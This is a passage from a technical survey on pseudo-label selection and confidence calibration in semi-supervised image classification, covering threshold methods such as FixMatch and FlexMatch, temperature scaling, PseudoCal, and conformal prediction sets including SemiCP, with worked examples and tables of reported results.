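Whatever loss a method uses, it has to decide which pseudo-labels to accept. Precision and recall measure how well it chooses. Precision is the share of accepted pseudo-labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct pseudo-labels that the method accepts. Calculating either requires true labels, so researchers use benchmarks with labels hidden from the model.

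### What a threshold gives up

Suppose a model calls 500 unlabelled images ships and another 500 cats. It is right about 475 of the ships and 325 of the cats, but it is less confident about cats. Two thresholds might then give these results:

| Threshold | Accepted | Right | Precision | Recall | Recall, "ship" | Recall, "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 800 | 720 | 90% | 90% | 98% | 78% |
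| 0.95 | 450 | 440 | 98% | 55% | 83% | 14% |

The higher threshold cuts the number of wrong labels from 80 to 10, but it also rejects 280 correct ones, mostly for images of cats. If the model then trains on 400 ships and only 50 cats, its confidence on cats may stay low.

Sohn and colleagues measured the trade-off for FixMatch on one set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels. These are some of their results at the end of training:

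| Threshold | Share accepted | Wrong among accepted | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 removed more than 40% of the wrong labels, yet test error rose slightly. More accurate pseudo-labels therefore need not produce a better model, although the difference in error is too small to show that 0.99 is worse. The best threshold also varies between datasets, and Sohn and colleagues used 0.7 for ImageNet.

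With fewer labels, FixMatch can fail on a whole class. Kim, Min and colleagues (2022) report in *ConMatch* that, after training with 40 CIFAR-10 labels, FixMatch correctly classified 94% of dogs but only 28% of cats. They attribute this to confirmation bias and consider the high figure for dogs misleading because the two classes look alike.

### Adapting the threshold

FlexMatch gives each class its own threshold. It counts the unlabelled images that the model assigns to class $c$ with confidence of at least $\tau$:

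$$\sigma(c) = \sum_n \mathbf{1}\left[\max(q_n) \ge \tau\right]\,\mathbf{1}\left[\hat q_n = c\right]$$

In its simplest form, the method then divides this count by the largest count for any class and multiplies the result by $\tau$. If 2,000 images pass the threshold as ships, the most for any class, and 800 pass as cats, the threshold for cats falls from 0.95 to 0.38. The count uses no true labels and includes confident mistakes, although *Exploring the Boundaries of Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) describes it as per-class accuracy.

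Zhang (2021) reports that, with four labels per class, FlexMatch cut FixMatch's error rate by a relative 14% on CIFAR-100 and 19% on STL-10. FlexMatch also did much better on cats in Kim and colleagues' comparison, with 88% accuracy.

FreeMatch adjusts both an overall threshold and the thresholds for individual classes. The overall threshold follows the model's average confidence on unlabelled images, so it starts low and rises during training. SoftMatch replaces the cut-off with a weight. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the recent mean and standard deviation of confidence, an image with confidence $\kappa$ below $\mu$ gets the weight

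$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\kappa-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and an image above $\mu$ gets a weight of 1. With a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a confidence of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.61 and a confidence of 0.6 gives 0.01.

Liu, He and Liu (2026), in *CoVar*, list test error rates for all four methods:

| Method | CIFAR-100, 4 labels per class | STL-10, 4 per class | SVHN, 25 per class |
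|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 53.4% | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| FlexMatch | 50.1% | 22.2% | 5.0% |
| FreeMatch | 49.2% | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| SoftMatch | 49.6% | 22.4% | 2.1% |

Adapting to the model's confidence helped greatly on STL-10, but FlexMatch and FreeMatch roughly doubled the error rate on SVHN. Kim and colleagues attribute FlexMatch's result to SVHN's unequal class sizes. A rare class produces few confident predictions even when the model recognises it well, so FlexMatch lowers its threshold and accepts wrong labels. SoftMatch avoided the problem on SVHN and was close to the best method on the other two datasets, so it is a sensible first choice among the four.

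### Filtering by uncertainty

All four methods rely on the model's softmax confidence. *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) added a second test, which later selection methods build on. Its uncertainty-aware selection runs each image through the network ten times with dropout on and measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of the class probability across those passes. It accepts a pseudo-label only if the probability is at least 0.7 and the standard deviation is at most 0.05. If half the passes gave "cat" a probability of 0.8 and the other half 1.0, the standard deviation would be 0.1, so the method would reject the pseudo-label even though the probability was above 0.7 in every pass.

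The method also trains on images it can't assign to a class. If the probability of a class is at most 0.05 and its standard deviation is at most 0.005, the image gets a negative label for that class, such as "not a ship". Training on this label lowers the class's probability without specifying which other class is correct.

After each round, the procedure labels all the unlabelled images again and trains a new network from scratch, so a mistake from one round doesn't automatically carry over to the next. The table shows how selection worked with 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 49,000 unlabelled images. The last two columns are calculated from the reported precision.

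| Selection | Accepted | Precision | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything, first round | 49,000 | 72.0% | 35,300 | 13,700 |
| Uncertainty-aware, first round | 20,217 | 94.9% | 19,200 | 1,000 |
| Uncertainty-aware, after ten rounds | 45,629 | 90.3% | 41,200 | 4,400 |

In the first round, the method had a recall of 54%. Selecting by confidence alone gave a precision of 77.4% but accepted more images. A stricter confidence threshold might also have been more precise, so a fairer comparison would have both approaches accept the same number of images.

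Rizve and colleagues' test errors give stronger evidence that the uncertainty filter helps. With 1,000 labels, the error rate was 22.6% when they trained on every pseudo-label and 16.5% when they selected by confidence. It fell to 13.7% when they used dropout only to improve the confidence scores, and to 8.1% with the full method. The full method without negative labels had an error rate of 9.5%, so most of the drop from 13.7% to 8.1% came from the uncertainty filter.

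The uncertainty score uses no true labels, but Rizve and colleagues chose the thresholds on 1,000 labelled validation images, as many as they used for training in this experiment. The choice of thresholds may not matter much, since any uncertainty limit below 0.1 gave similar results and the same thresholds worked on other datasets. Measuring uncertainty across random augmentations instead of dropout passes gave almost the same error rate, 8.3%. *An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction* (2023) keeps the framework but measures uncertainty with a set of possible classes for each image.

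### Learning a score from agreement between views

ConMatch trains a small network to estimate confidence. It uses one weak view and two strong views of each unlabelled image, and each strong view supplies a pseudo-label for the other. If $\hat q_1$ and $\hat q_2$ are these pseudo-labels, $p_1$ and $p_2$ the class probabilities and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the estimated confidences, the added loss is

$$c_1\,H(\hat q_1, p_2) + c_2\,H(\hat q_2, p_1)$$

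so the view with the higher estimated confidence has more influence on the other.

The estimator receives the image's internal features and its logits. On unlabelled images, it learns from agreement between the weak view and each strong view:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = c\,H\left(p^{\text{weak}}, p^{\text{strong}}\right) - \ln c$$

The first term lowers $c$ when the views disagree, and the second stops it from falling to zero. For a given cross-entropy $H$, the loss is lowest at $c = 1/H$, or at $c = 1$ if $H$ is below 1, so it reduces the score only when the views disagree strongly. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 1 on the weak view and 0.5 on the strong view. Then $H$ is 0.69 and the best value of $c$ is 1. If the probability on the strong view is 0.1 instead, $H$ is 2.3 and the best value is 0.43.

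A second loss uses the true labels to train the estimator to output 1 when the classifier is right about a labelled image and 0 when it is wrong. With only 40 labelled images, however, the classifier will probably soon fit them all, which brings back the earlier problem with reusing training labels. From then on, only disagreement between views can train the estimator to give low scores.

Kim and colleagues tracked precision and recall during training with 40 CIFAR-10 labels, and ConMatch was higher than FixMatch on both. They plot the results but give no numbers in the text. They counted a ConMatch pseudo-label as accepted when its score exceeded 0.5, whereas FixMatch required a softmax confidence of 0.95. ConMatch's score also separated right from wrong predictions better across all possible cut-offs, so its advantage doesn't depend only on the cut-offs they chose. But each score came from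 a different model, and ConMatch's model was more accurate. Isolating the effect of the score would require applying both scores to the same predictions.

Weighting the two strong views by confidence is essential to ConMatch. When Kim and colleagues gave both views equal weight, training collapsed and the error rate was 77.5%. The error rate fell to 7.1% with a confidence estimator that used only the logits, and to 5.1% when the estimator also used features.

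They also tested a simpler version whose score uses no trained estimator or true labels. It computes $1/H$ for each strong view and rescales the two values to sum to one. Adding this version to FixMatch reduced the error rate from 13.8% to 6.8%, about four fifths of the full method's improvement. But with FlexMatch on CIFAR-100, the simpler version raised the error rate from 39.9% to 44.9%, while the trained estimator reduced it to 38.9%.

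### Reconstructing a confidence from stability

VCC, the selection method in *VCC-INFUSE*, uses no true labels to train its score. It measures three kinds of instability:

- the entropy of the average prediction over several dropout passes
- the change in class probabilities since the previous epoch
- the difference between the predictions of the current network and those of a copy whose weights are a running average (the method swaps parts of the two networks to make their predictions less alike)

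VCC rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 over recent images and adds their squares, together with a term for softmax confidence, to get a score $s$. (As printed, the formula gives a higher $s$, and so a lower final confidence, to images with higher softmax confidence, which is presumably a mistake.) It then converts $s$ into a confidence by comparing the image with recent images that have the same pseudo-label:

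$$\tilde r = \kappa_{\min} + \frac{s_{\max} - s}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\,(\kappa_{\max} - \kappa_{\min})$$

Here $\kappa_{\min}$ and $\kappa_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest softmax confidences among those images, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are their lowest and highest scores. If recent "cat" predictions have confidences from 0.4 to 1.0 and scores from 0.2 to 2.2, a prediction with a score of 0.7 gets a confidence of 0.85.

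This value can jump when the group of recent images changes, so VCC trains a variational autoencoder to reproduce it. The encoder turns the image and its class probabilities into the mean and spread of a normal distribution. The decoder takes a random draw from that distribution and outputs a confidence $r$, which VCC uses to select pseudo-labels. Training brings $r$ close to $\tilde r$ and keeps the distribution near a standard normal one, which smooths out some of the noise in the individual targets.

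The conversion assumes that the model's highest and lowest confidences are roughly right, because calibration errors in supervised networks mostly occur between those extremes. With few labels this assumption can fail badly, as it did for FixMatch and FlexMatch in the CIFAR-100 results of Rahman and colleagues. VCC can lower the confidence of an unstable prediction, but the range of confidences it uses still comes from an overconfident model.

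With 400 CIFAR-100 labels, VCC lowered FixMatch's expected calibration error (ECE) from 38.2% to 35.9% and its error rate from 46.4% to 43.3%. ECE stayed at just over 80% of the error rate, so the model's overconfidence fell only in proportion to its mistakes. With FlexMatch, the ratio of ECE to error rate fell from 73% to 68%.

In further tests using FlexMatch with 2,500 labels, VCC reduced the error rate from 26.5% to 25.3%, but only to 25.8% without the autoencoder. Of the three instability measures, the change between epochs mattered most, and removing it raised the error rate to 26.0%. This fits the earlier evidence that consistency over training is a useful signal.

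### Using the rest of the probability

Two predictions can have the same confidence but different rivals. A model that gives "cat" 0.91 may divide the other 0.09 evenly among nine classes or give all of it to "dog". CoVar, which Liu and colleagues first posted in January 2026, treats the second prediction as less reliable. With $K$ classes and a top probability $\kappa$, it measures the spread of the remaining probabilities by their variance:

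$$v = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne \hat y}\left(p_k - \frac{1-\kappa}{K-1}\right)^2$$

It combines the two quantities in a score, where lower is better:

$$-\ln \kappa + \frac{(K-1)^2}{2(1-\kappa)}\,v$$

For the evenly divided prediction, $v$ is 0 and the score is 0.09. If "dog" gets all of the remaining probability, $v$ is 0.0008 and the score is 0.45. A prediction with a confidence of 0.7 and no strong rival scores 0.36, so CoVar would rank it above the 0.91 prediction with "dog" as a rival.

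The score comes from approximating the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and a target that favours the class the model already predicts. The calculation doesn't use true labels, so a low score means only that the prediction is close to that target.

CoVar splits each batch of predictions into two groups instead of putting a fixed cut-off on the score. It plots each prediction by the two terms and splits the points using a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of points. The split therefore depends on which images are in the batch. Predictions that are better than the average of the more reliable group on both terms get full weight, and the others get less weight the further they are from that average. For image classification, Liu and colleagues also kept some thresholds from SimPLE, the semi-supervised method they added CoVar to.

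The best evidence for CoVar's selection of pseudo-labels comes from segmentation. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on different groups of pixels from Pascal VOC, with a quarter of the images labelled, and measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Pseudo-labels used | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Confidence at least 0.95 | 77.2% |
| Confidence at least 0.95 and selected by CoVar | 78.9% |
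| All those selected by CoVar | 79.8% |
| Selected by either rule | 78.5% |

Removing the confident pseudo-labels that CoVar rejected improved the final result, and so did adding the less confident ones it accepted. The rest of the training stayed the same, so the experiment links these improvements directly to the choice of pseudo-labels.

For image classification, Liu and colleagues report only error rates. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, CoVar had an error rate of 4.75%, compared with 5.13% for SimPLE itself and 8.75% for a fixed threshold of 0.95 in one comparison. The gain over SimPLE is therefore much smaller than the gain over the fixed threshold.

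### Whether the scores inherit the model's mistakes

A score based on the model's own predictions can be high even when those predictions are wrong. Suppose the model classifies the earlier cluster of dogs as cats with confidence 0.99, and the prediction hardly changes between views, epochs and dropout passes. Uncertainty-aware selection would accept the label because the prediction varies so little. In ConMatch, the views would agree, and there would be no labelled image from the cluster to show that they were wrong. VCC would assign a confidence close to the highest among recent "cat" predictions.

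CoVar would accept the label as well. Its variance term carries more weight as confidence rises, but less probability is then left to vary. The largest possible penalty, when a single rival gets all the remaining probability, works out as

$$\frac{(1-\kappa)(K-2)}{2}$$

With ten classes and a confidence of 0.99, this is only 0.04. CoVar can therefore flag a confident prediction when another class still has noticeable probability, but not when training has already suppressed the other classes' probabilities.

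*VCC-INFUSE* tests whether calibration can be learned from pseudo-labels. It uses them in place of true labels in MMCE, a training penalty that compares confidence with labels. With FlexMatch and 2,500 CIFAR-100 labels, this raised the error rate from 26.5% to 28.4% and ECE from 16.9% to 18.2%. Fitting a version of temperature scaling to pseudo-labels barely helped, with an error rate of 26.4% and an ECE of 16.5%. VCC did better than both, so how a method uses the model's predictions matters.

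Selection can still correct mistakes that have not become stable. When Kim and colleagues added ConMatch to FixMatch, accuracy on cats rose from 28% to 86%, while accuracy on dogs fell from 94% to 89%. The model was evidently misclassifying fewer cats as dogs.

### Better selection and better accuracy

Lower test error is only indirect evidence of better selection, because these methods also change other parts of training. For example, ConMatch adds a second strong view and a new loss, and uncertainty-aware selection adds negative labels. But many users care about final error rates, so the table gives them for CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, before and after adding each selection method.

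| Base method | Added | Error before | Error after | True labels train the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | ConMatch | 48.9% | 48.0% | Yes |
| FixMatch | VCC | 46.5% | 43.3% | No |
| FlexMatch | ConMatch | 39.9% | 38.9% | Yes |
| FlexMatch | VCC | 40.4% | 38.0% | No |
| SimMatch | VCC | 37.8% | 37.2% | No |
| SimPLE | CoVar | 50.6% | 47.5% | No |

Of these methods, only ConMatch trains its confidence score on true labels, and it improved accuracy less than VCC did with the same base methods. In both sets of experiments, FlexMatch alone, which uses an adaptive threshold, also made fewer errors than FixMatch with an added confidence score. Someone using FixMatch on similar data should therefore try an adaptive threshold before training a separate confidence estimator.

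VCC's benefit shrinks with more labels. On CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels, it reduced FixMatch's error rate only from 28.1% to 27.8%. It can also hurt accuracy, as when it raised SimMatch's error rate from 2.1% to 4.4% on SVHN with 1,000 labels.

Results with 40 CIFAR-10 labels need particular caution. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch five times on the same 40 labels, changing only the random seed, and the error rate ranged from 5.5% to 13.3%. ConMatch's error rate of 5.1% is far below the 13.8% that Kim and colleagues give for FixMatch, but much closer to the 7.5% that *VCC-INFUSE* reports for FixMatch with the same number of labels.

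## Using a few labels to turn a ranking into probabilities or guarantees

Confidence scores can rank predictions well without giving the probability that each one is right. Squaring the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gives 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, which are in the same order, so every measure of ranking stays the same. This holds for any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher. As the two-worlds example showed, unlabelled images alone can't determine which scale is correct, so labels are needed. A small labelled set can either turn the scores into probabilities or set a rule for which classes to list as possible answers.

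### Temperature scaling

The most popular correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, and UDA sharpens its pseudo-labels this way, with $T = 0.4$. Changing the temperature never changes the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear correction of the logits always preserves the predicted class.

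To choose $T$, one takes $n$ labelled images that the model has not trained on and minimises the usual classification loss, with the network itself fixed:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T>0}\ -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

where $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$. Right predictions favour a lower temperature and wrong ones a higher temperature.

Suppose there are two classes and the model's top logit leads by 4 on every image, so its confidence is always 0.98. If it is right on 8 of 10 held-out images, the loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.8, which requires $T = 4/\ln 4$, or 2.89. The next table shows how much $T$ depends on chance. The last column gives the probability of each result if the true accuracy is 80%.

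| Right out of 10 | Fitted temperature | Corrected confidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.72 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 8 | 2.89 | 0.80 | 30% |
| 9 | 1.82 | 0.90 | 27% |
| 10 | approaches 0 | approaches 1 | 11% |

The problem in the last row is general. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a single best temperature exists if the model makes at least one mistake on the held-out set. When the set is too small, the model may make no mistakes on it. Lowering the temperature then always reduces the loss, so fitting the temperature can make an overconfident model completely certain.

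They suggest two safeguards. One requires $T \ge 1$, so the correction can never raise confidence. The other is a form of Laplace smoothing, whose simplest version would add one imaginary right prediction and one imaginary wrong one. With ten right predictions out of ten, the corrected confidence would then be 11/12, or 0.92. Mattei and Loureiro also describe choosing the temperature so that average confidence equals accuracy, but this rule fails in the same way when there are no mistakes.

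More flexible corrections need more labels. Matrix scaling replaces the single temperature with a matrix of weights and a constant for each class, a total of 10,100 parameters for CIFAR-100. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that using a single parameter helps prevent overfitting on small datasets with many classes, but cannot fix every pattern of miscalibration. For example, one temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on hard images and underconfident on easy ones.

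### Calibrating a score that is not a probability

Temperature scaling needs logits or class probabilities, so it can't convert a score such as training consistency. Guo and colleagues describe older methods for two-class problems that can, if the two classes are "right" and "wrong". Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives a prediction with score $s$ the probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

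With $a = 6$ and $b = -4$, a consistency of 1 becomes a probability of 0.88 and a consistency of 0.5 becomes 0.27.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. The five predictions used earlier to calculate AURC were, from lowest to highest confidence, wrong, right, wrong, right and right. Isotonic regression gives them probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A user would then treat the top two predictions as certain based on only five labels, so Platt scaling is safer with a small sample.

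### The cost of holding labels back

Labels held back for calibration can't be used for training. In Li and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy was about eight points lower with 2,500 labels than with 5,000. Holding back only 50 would reduce accuracy only slightly, but the fitted confidence would have the wide margin of error described earlier. Loh and colleagues avoided this trade-off by calibrating during training.

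An image held out for calibration can still be used in training without its label. This suits a user who wants to know which predictions to trust within the unlabelled collection. If the user wants to judge predictions on new images, the calibration images should stay out of training altogether, because pseudo-label training may raise the model's confidence in its predictions on them.

Researchers sometimes leave the labels used for calibration out of their reported label count. In *PseudoMapLabeler*, Tsuchiya, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) train a system that draws road maps from a car's sensors, using few labelled scenes and many unlabelled ones. They fit the temperature on the labelled validation set of nuScenes, a standard driving dataset. A team with only the small training set would have to label more scenes to do the same.

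### Why the model's own pseudo-labels fail

Since unlabelled images are plentiful, it is tempting to fit the temperature to the model's pseudo-labels. However, a pseudo-label is by definition the model's top class, so every prediction counts as right. If $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit, the loss on one image is

$$-\ln \max_k\, p_k(T) = \ln\left(1 + \sum_{k \ne \hat y} e^{-(z_{\max} - z_k)/T}\right)$$

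When the classifier makes no mistakes on the labeled images, every term in the sum shrinks as $T$ falls. For logits of 3, 1 and 0, where the correct class has logit 3, the loss is 0.46 at $T = 2$, 0.17 at $T = 1$ and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$. Adding more images doesn't help if the classifier gets those right too.

*Pseudo-Calibration* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about domain adaptation, in which a model learns from labelled images of one kind, such as photographs, and adapts to unlabelled images of another, such as sketches. The preprint, *PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023), tests the approach on nine tasks. Results for four of them appear below, in per cent. The last column gives results with the temperature fitted to true labels, which would not be available in practice.

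| Unlabelled images | Error rate | ECE before | ECE, pseudo-labels | ECE, mixed images | ECE, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office objects | 32.5 | 16.4 | 32.5 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Clip art, first method | 47.0 | 9.8 | 47.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sketches | 65.7 | 34.7 | 65.7 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Clip art, second method | 35.5 | 21.4 | 35.5 | 13.7 | 1.6 |

With pseudo-labels, ECE equals the error rate, the value for a model that is certain of every prediction. The same is true of the other five tasks, to within rounding. Using only the more confident pseudo-labels barely helped, with an ECE of 31.7% instead of 32.5% on the first task. (The version in *VCC-INFUSE*, mentioned in the previous section, left ECE almost unchanged, so its fit must have stopped well short of this limit.)

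### Creating mistakes by mixing images

PseudoCal, the method in the "mixed images" column, builds a labelled set in which the model does make mistakes:

1. It pairs unlabelled images that have different pseudo-labels.
2. It blends 65% of the first image with 35% of the second and labels the blend with the first image's pseudo-label.
3. It runs the model on the blends. Some predictions match the label and others don't.
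4. It fits the temperature to the blends and applies it to the original images.

For example, a blend of 65% cat and 35% ship is labeled "cat". If the model still predicts "cat", the first image probably lies far from the boundary between classes, where predictions are more often right. If the prediction changes, the image probably lies near the boundary. Hu and colleagues argue that the blends should therefore contain about the same mix of right and wrong predictions as the real images.

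Pairing images with different pseudo-labels is essential. With pairs that shared a pseudo-label, ECE on the first task rose from 16.4% to 19.3%.

The explanation is weaker for individual images than for the whole set. On the first task, a blend and its main image were both right or both wrong 62% of the time. If the blends were as accurate as the real images and the outcomes were unrelated, they would still match 56% of the time. The method evidently works because the overall statistics are similar, and these depend on the blending ratio. A ratio near 0.5 creates more mistakes than one near 1. Hu and colleagues found that ratios between 0.6 and 0.7 worked best, and they used 0.65 in every experiment.

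PseudoCal doesn't check that the model makes mistakes as often on the blends as on real images. For example, if the model calls a cluster of unlabelled dogs cats, a blend of one of those dogs with a ship would count as right whenever the model said "cat". PseudoCal also failed on a sketch task where accuracy was only 22%. It reduced ECE from 58.9% to 47.8%, whereas calibrating with true labels gave 5.9%. When ECE was already low, PseudoCal sometimes raised it, in one case from 4.6% to 6.6%.

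These results may not carry over to training with few labels. Hu and colleagues' models learned from a full labelled set of another kind of image. Also, methods such as CalibrateMix train on blended images, which could make a model more stable on blends, so that it makes too few mistakes on them. PseudoCal blends pairs of pseudo-labelled images, which Rahman and colleagues avoid in training, but any wrong labels in PseudoCal affect only the temperature. Anyone with a few dozen spare labels could use them to check whether the fitted temperature brings average confidence close to accuracy.

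*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) proves that pseudo-labels can improve calibration when labels are scarce but can worsen it when labels are sufficient. In both cases, adding mixup, which blends examples during training, improves calibration under the theorems' conditions. These results are about training the model, so they don't justify PseudoCal's way of choosing a temperature.

Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, use labels more directly. They measure the model's accuracy on labelled images from the original domain, adjust that figure to estimate its accuracy on images from the new domain, and then calibrate its confidence on the new images to match the estimate.

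A similar approach would suit semi-supervised learning, which usually needs no adjustment for a new kind of image. Average confidence can be computed without labels, so the user can estimate it from thousands of unlabelled images and use the few labels only to measure accuracy. In the running example, the user would raise the temperature until average confidence fell from about 92% to the held-out accuracy of around 72%. With 50 held-out labels, that accuracy would still have a margin of error of 12 points.

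### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of a probability. Set coverage is the share of images whose set contains the true class, and the user chooses a target for it, such as 90%. The standard version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the classifier without the $n$ calibration images.
2. Give each calibration image a nonconformity score, which is high when the true class fits the model's output badly. The simplest is 1 minus the probability of the true class.
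3. For a target of $1-\alpha$, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new image, include every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With ten calibration images and a target of 90%, the position is 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. For a new image to which the model gives 0.55 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.10 for "ship", the set is "cat or dog".

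The guarantee doesn't require a calibrated or accurate model. If the calibration images and the new image come from the same distribution, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 11 scores. The set misses the true class only when the new score is the highest, which has probability 1/11. Average set coverage is therefore 10/11, or 90.9%.

This average covers many possible draws of ten images, but a user has only one. For continuous scores, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score*, give the distribution of set coverage across draws as

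$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\ n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For a target of 90%, this works out as follows.

| Calibration labels | Average set coverage | Chance of set coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 0.2% |

With ten labels, set coverage overshoots the 90% target by 0.009 on average, and its average distance from the target in either direction is about 0.066. Zhou and colleagues incorrectly give the second figure as the overshoot.

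With fewer than nine labels, the position in step 3 is larger than $n$, so a 90% guarantee requires listing every class for every image. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 labels to avoid this.

Set coverage is also an average over images, so it can be high overall but low for a particular group. If dogs in an unlabelled cluster make up 5% of the images and the model gives "dog" almost no probability on any of them, the prediction sets for those images can all miss the true class while overall set coverage is still 90%. Guaranteeing coverage for each class or group requires enough calibration labels in each.

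### SemiCP: adding unlabelled images

Zhou and colleagues' method, SemiCP, uses unlabelled images to make the threshold depend less on which images happen to be labelled. The simplest approach would be to score each unlabelled image as if its pseudo-label were true. These scores would be too low, because the pseudo-label is the class to which the model assigns the highest probability. The threshold would then also be too low, and the prediction sets would miss the true class too often.

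SemiCP corrects each score using the labelled image that looks most similar to the model. Let $S(x, y)$ be the nonconformity score of image $x$ with class $y$, and let $\hat y$ be the pseudo-label. For an unlabelled image $\tilde x$, the method finds the labelled image $x_j$ whose pseudo-label score is closest and computes

$$\tilde S(\tilde x) = S(\tilde x, \hat y) + \bigl[S(x_j, y_j) - S(x_j, \hat y_j)\bigr]$$

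Suppose there are two labelled images. The model classifies the first correctly with a confidence of 0.90, so its pseudo-label score and true score are both 0.10 and its correction is 0. The model classifies the second as a cat with a confidence of 0.60, but the image shows a dog, to which the model gave a probability of 0.25. The second image's pseudo-label score is 0.40 and its true score is 0.75, so its correction is the difference, 0.35. An unlabelled image with a confidence of 0.65 has a pseudo-label score of 0.35. This is closest to the second labelled image's pseudo-label score, so adding that image's correction gives a corrected score of 0.70. An unlabelled image with a confidence of 0.88 would match the first labelled image instead, and its score would stay at 0.12.

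The method then pools the $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled scores and picks the threshold as before, with $n+N$ in place of $n$. With 10 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled images, the threshold is the 3,610th score instead of the 10th.

Zhou and colleagues prove that average set coverage is at least $1-\alpha+\epsilon$, where

$$\epsilon = \frac{N}{N+n}\left[F_S(\tau) - F_{\tilde S}(\tau)\right]$$

Here $F_S(\tau)$ is the share of true scores at or below the threshold $\tau$, and $F_{\tilde S}(\tau)$ is the same share for the corrected scores. If 90% of the corrected scores but only 86% of the true ones are at or below the threshold, $\epsilon$ is about −0.04 and the guarantee drops to 86%.

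A second theorem covers a single calibration set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, set coverage differs from $1-\alpha+\epsilon$ by no more than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2(n+N)}}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is 43 points with ten labelled images alone and 2.1 points with 4,000 unlabelled images added. But adding unlabelled images doesn't remove $\epsilon$. Every corrected score reuses one of the same ten corrections, so $\epsilon$ also depends on which images have labels. If the model is right on all ten, every correction is zero and SemiCP is the same as using raw pseudo-labels. A third theorem shows that, under smoothness assumptions, the distribution of corrected scores approaches the true one as labelled images are added, but it contains unknown constants, so it gives no usable bound for ten labels.

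### How well SemiCP works

On CIFAR-10 with ten calibration labels and 4,000 unlabelled images, SemiCP reduced the average gap between the prediction sets' coverage and 90% from 6.4 percentage points to 1.1. The average set size fell from 1.6 classes to 1.27. These figures are averages over three nonconformity scores.

The choice of score makes a large difference on harder datasets. The table gives the average distance from the target, in percentage points, with 80 calibration labels. The cumulative score (APS) adds up the probabilities from the most probable class down to the class in question. The last column is for the hypothetical case where all the unlabelled images have been labelled.

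| Data | Score | Labels only | SemiCP | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 − probability | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 − probability | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | 1 − probability | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cumulative | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cumulative | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | Cumulative | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

SemiCP made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with the simple score. It helped greatly with the cumulative score, but the sets were too large to be very useful, averaging 39 of the 100 classes for CIFAR-100 and 167 of the 1,000 for ImageNet. Sets built with the simple score averaged fewer than two classes.

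The classifier's accuracy probably explains the pattern for the simple score. If more than 90% of predictions are correct, the threshold for a 90% target falls among the correct predictions, for which the pseudo-label score is already right. This was the case for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Its sets contained 0.9 classes on average, so some were empty, and always giving the top class would have exceeded the target. If accuracy is below 90%, the threshold falls among the mistakes and depends on corrections from the few labelled images that the model got wrong.

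Zhou and colleagues trained their CIFAR classifiers on all 50,000 labelled training images, so only the calibration labels were scarce. A model trained on few labels is usually less accurate. In their ImageNet test with 100 calibration labels, SemiCP did no better than ordinary conformal prediction, and sometimes did worse, when pseudo-label accuracy was low. The headline result is therefore little evidence of how SemiCP would perform in a project with only 40 labels in total.

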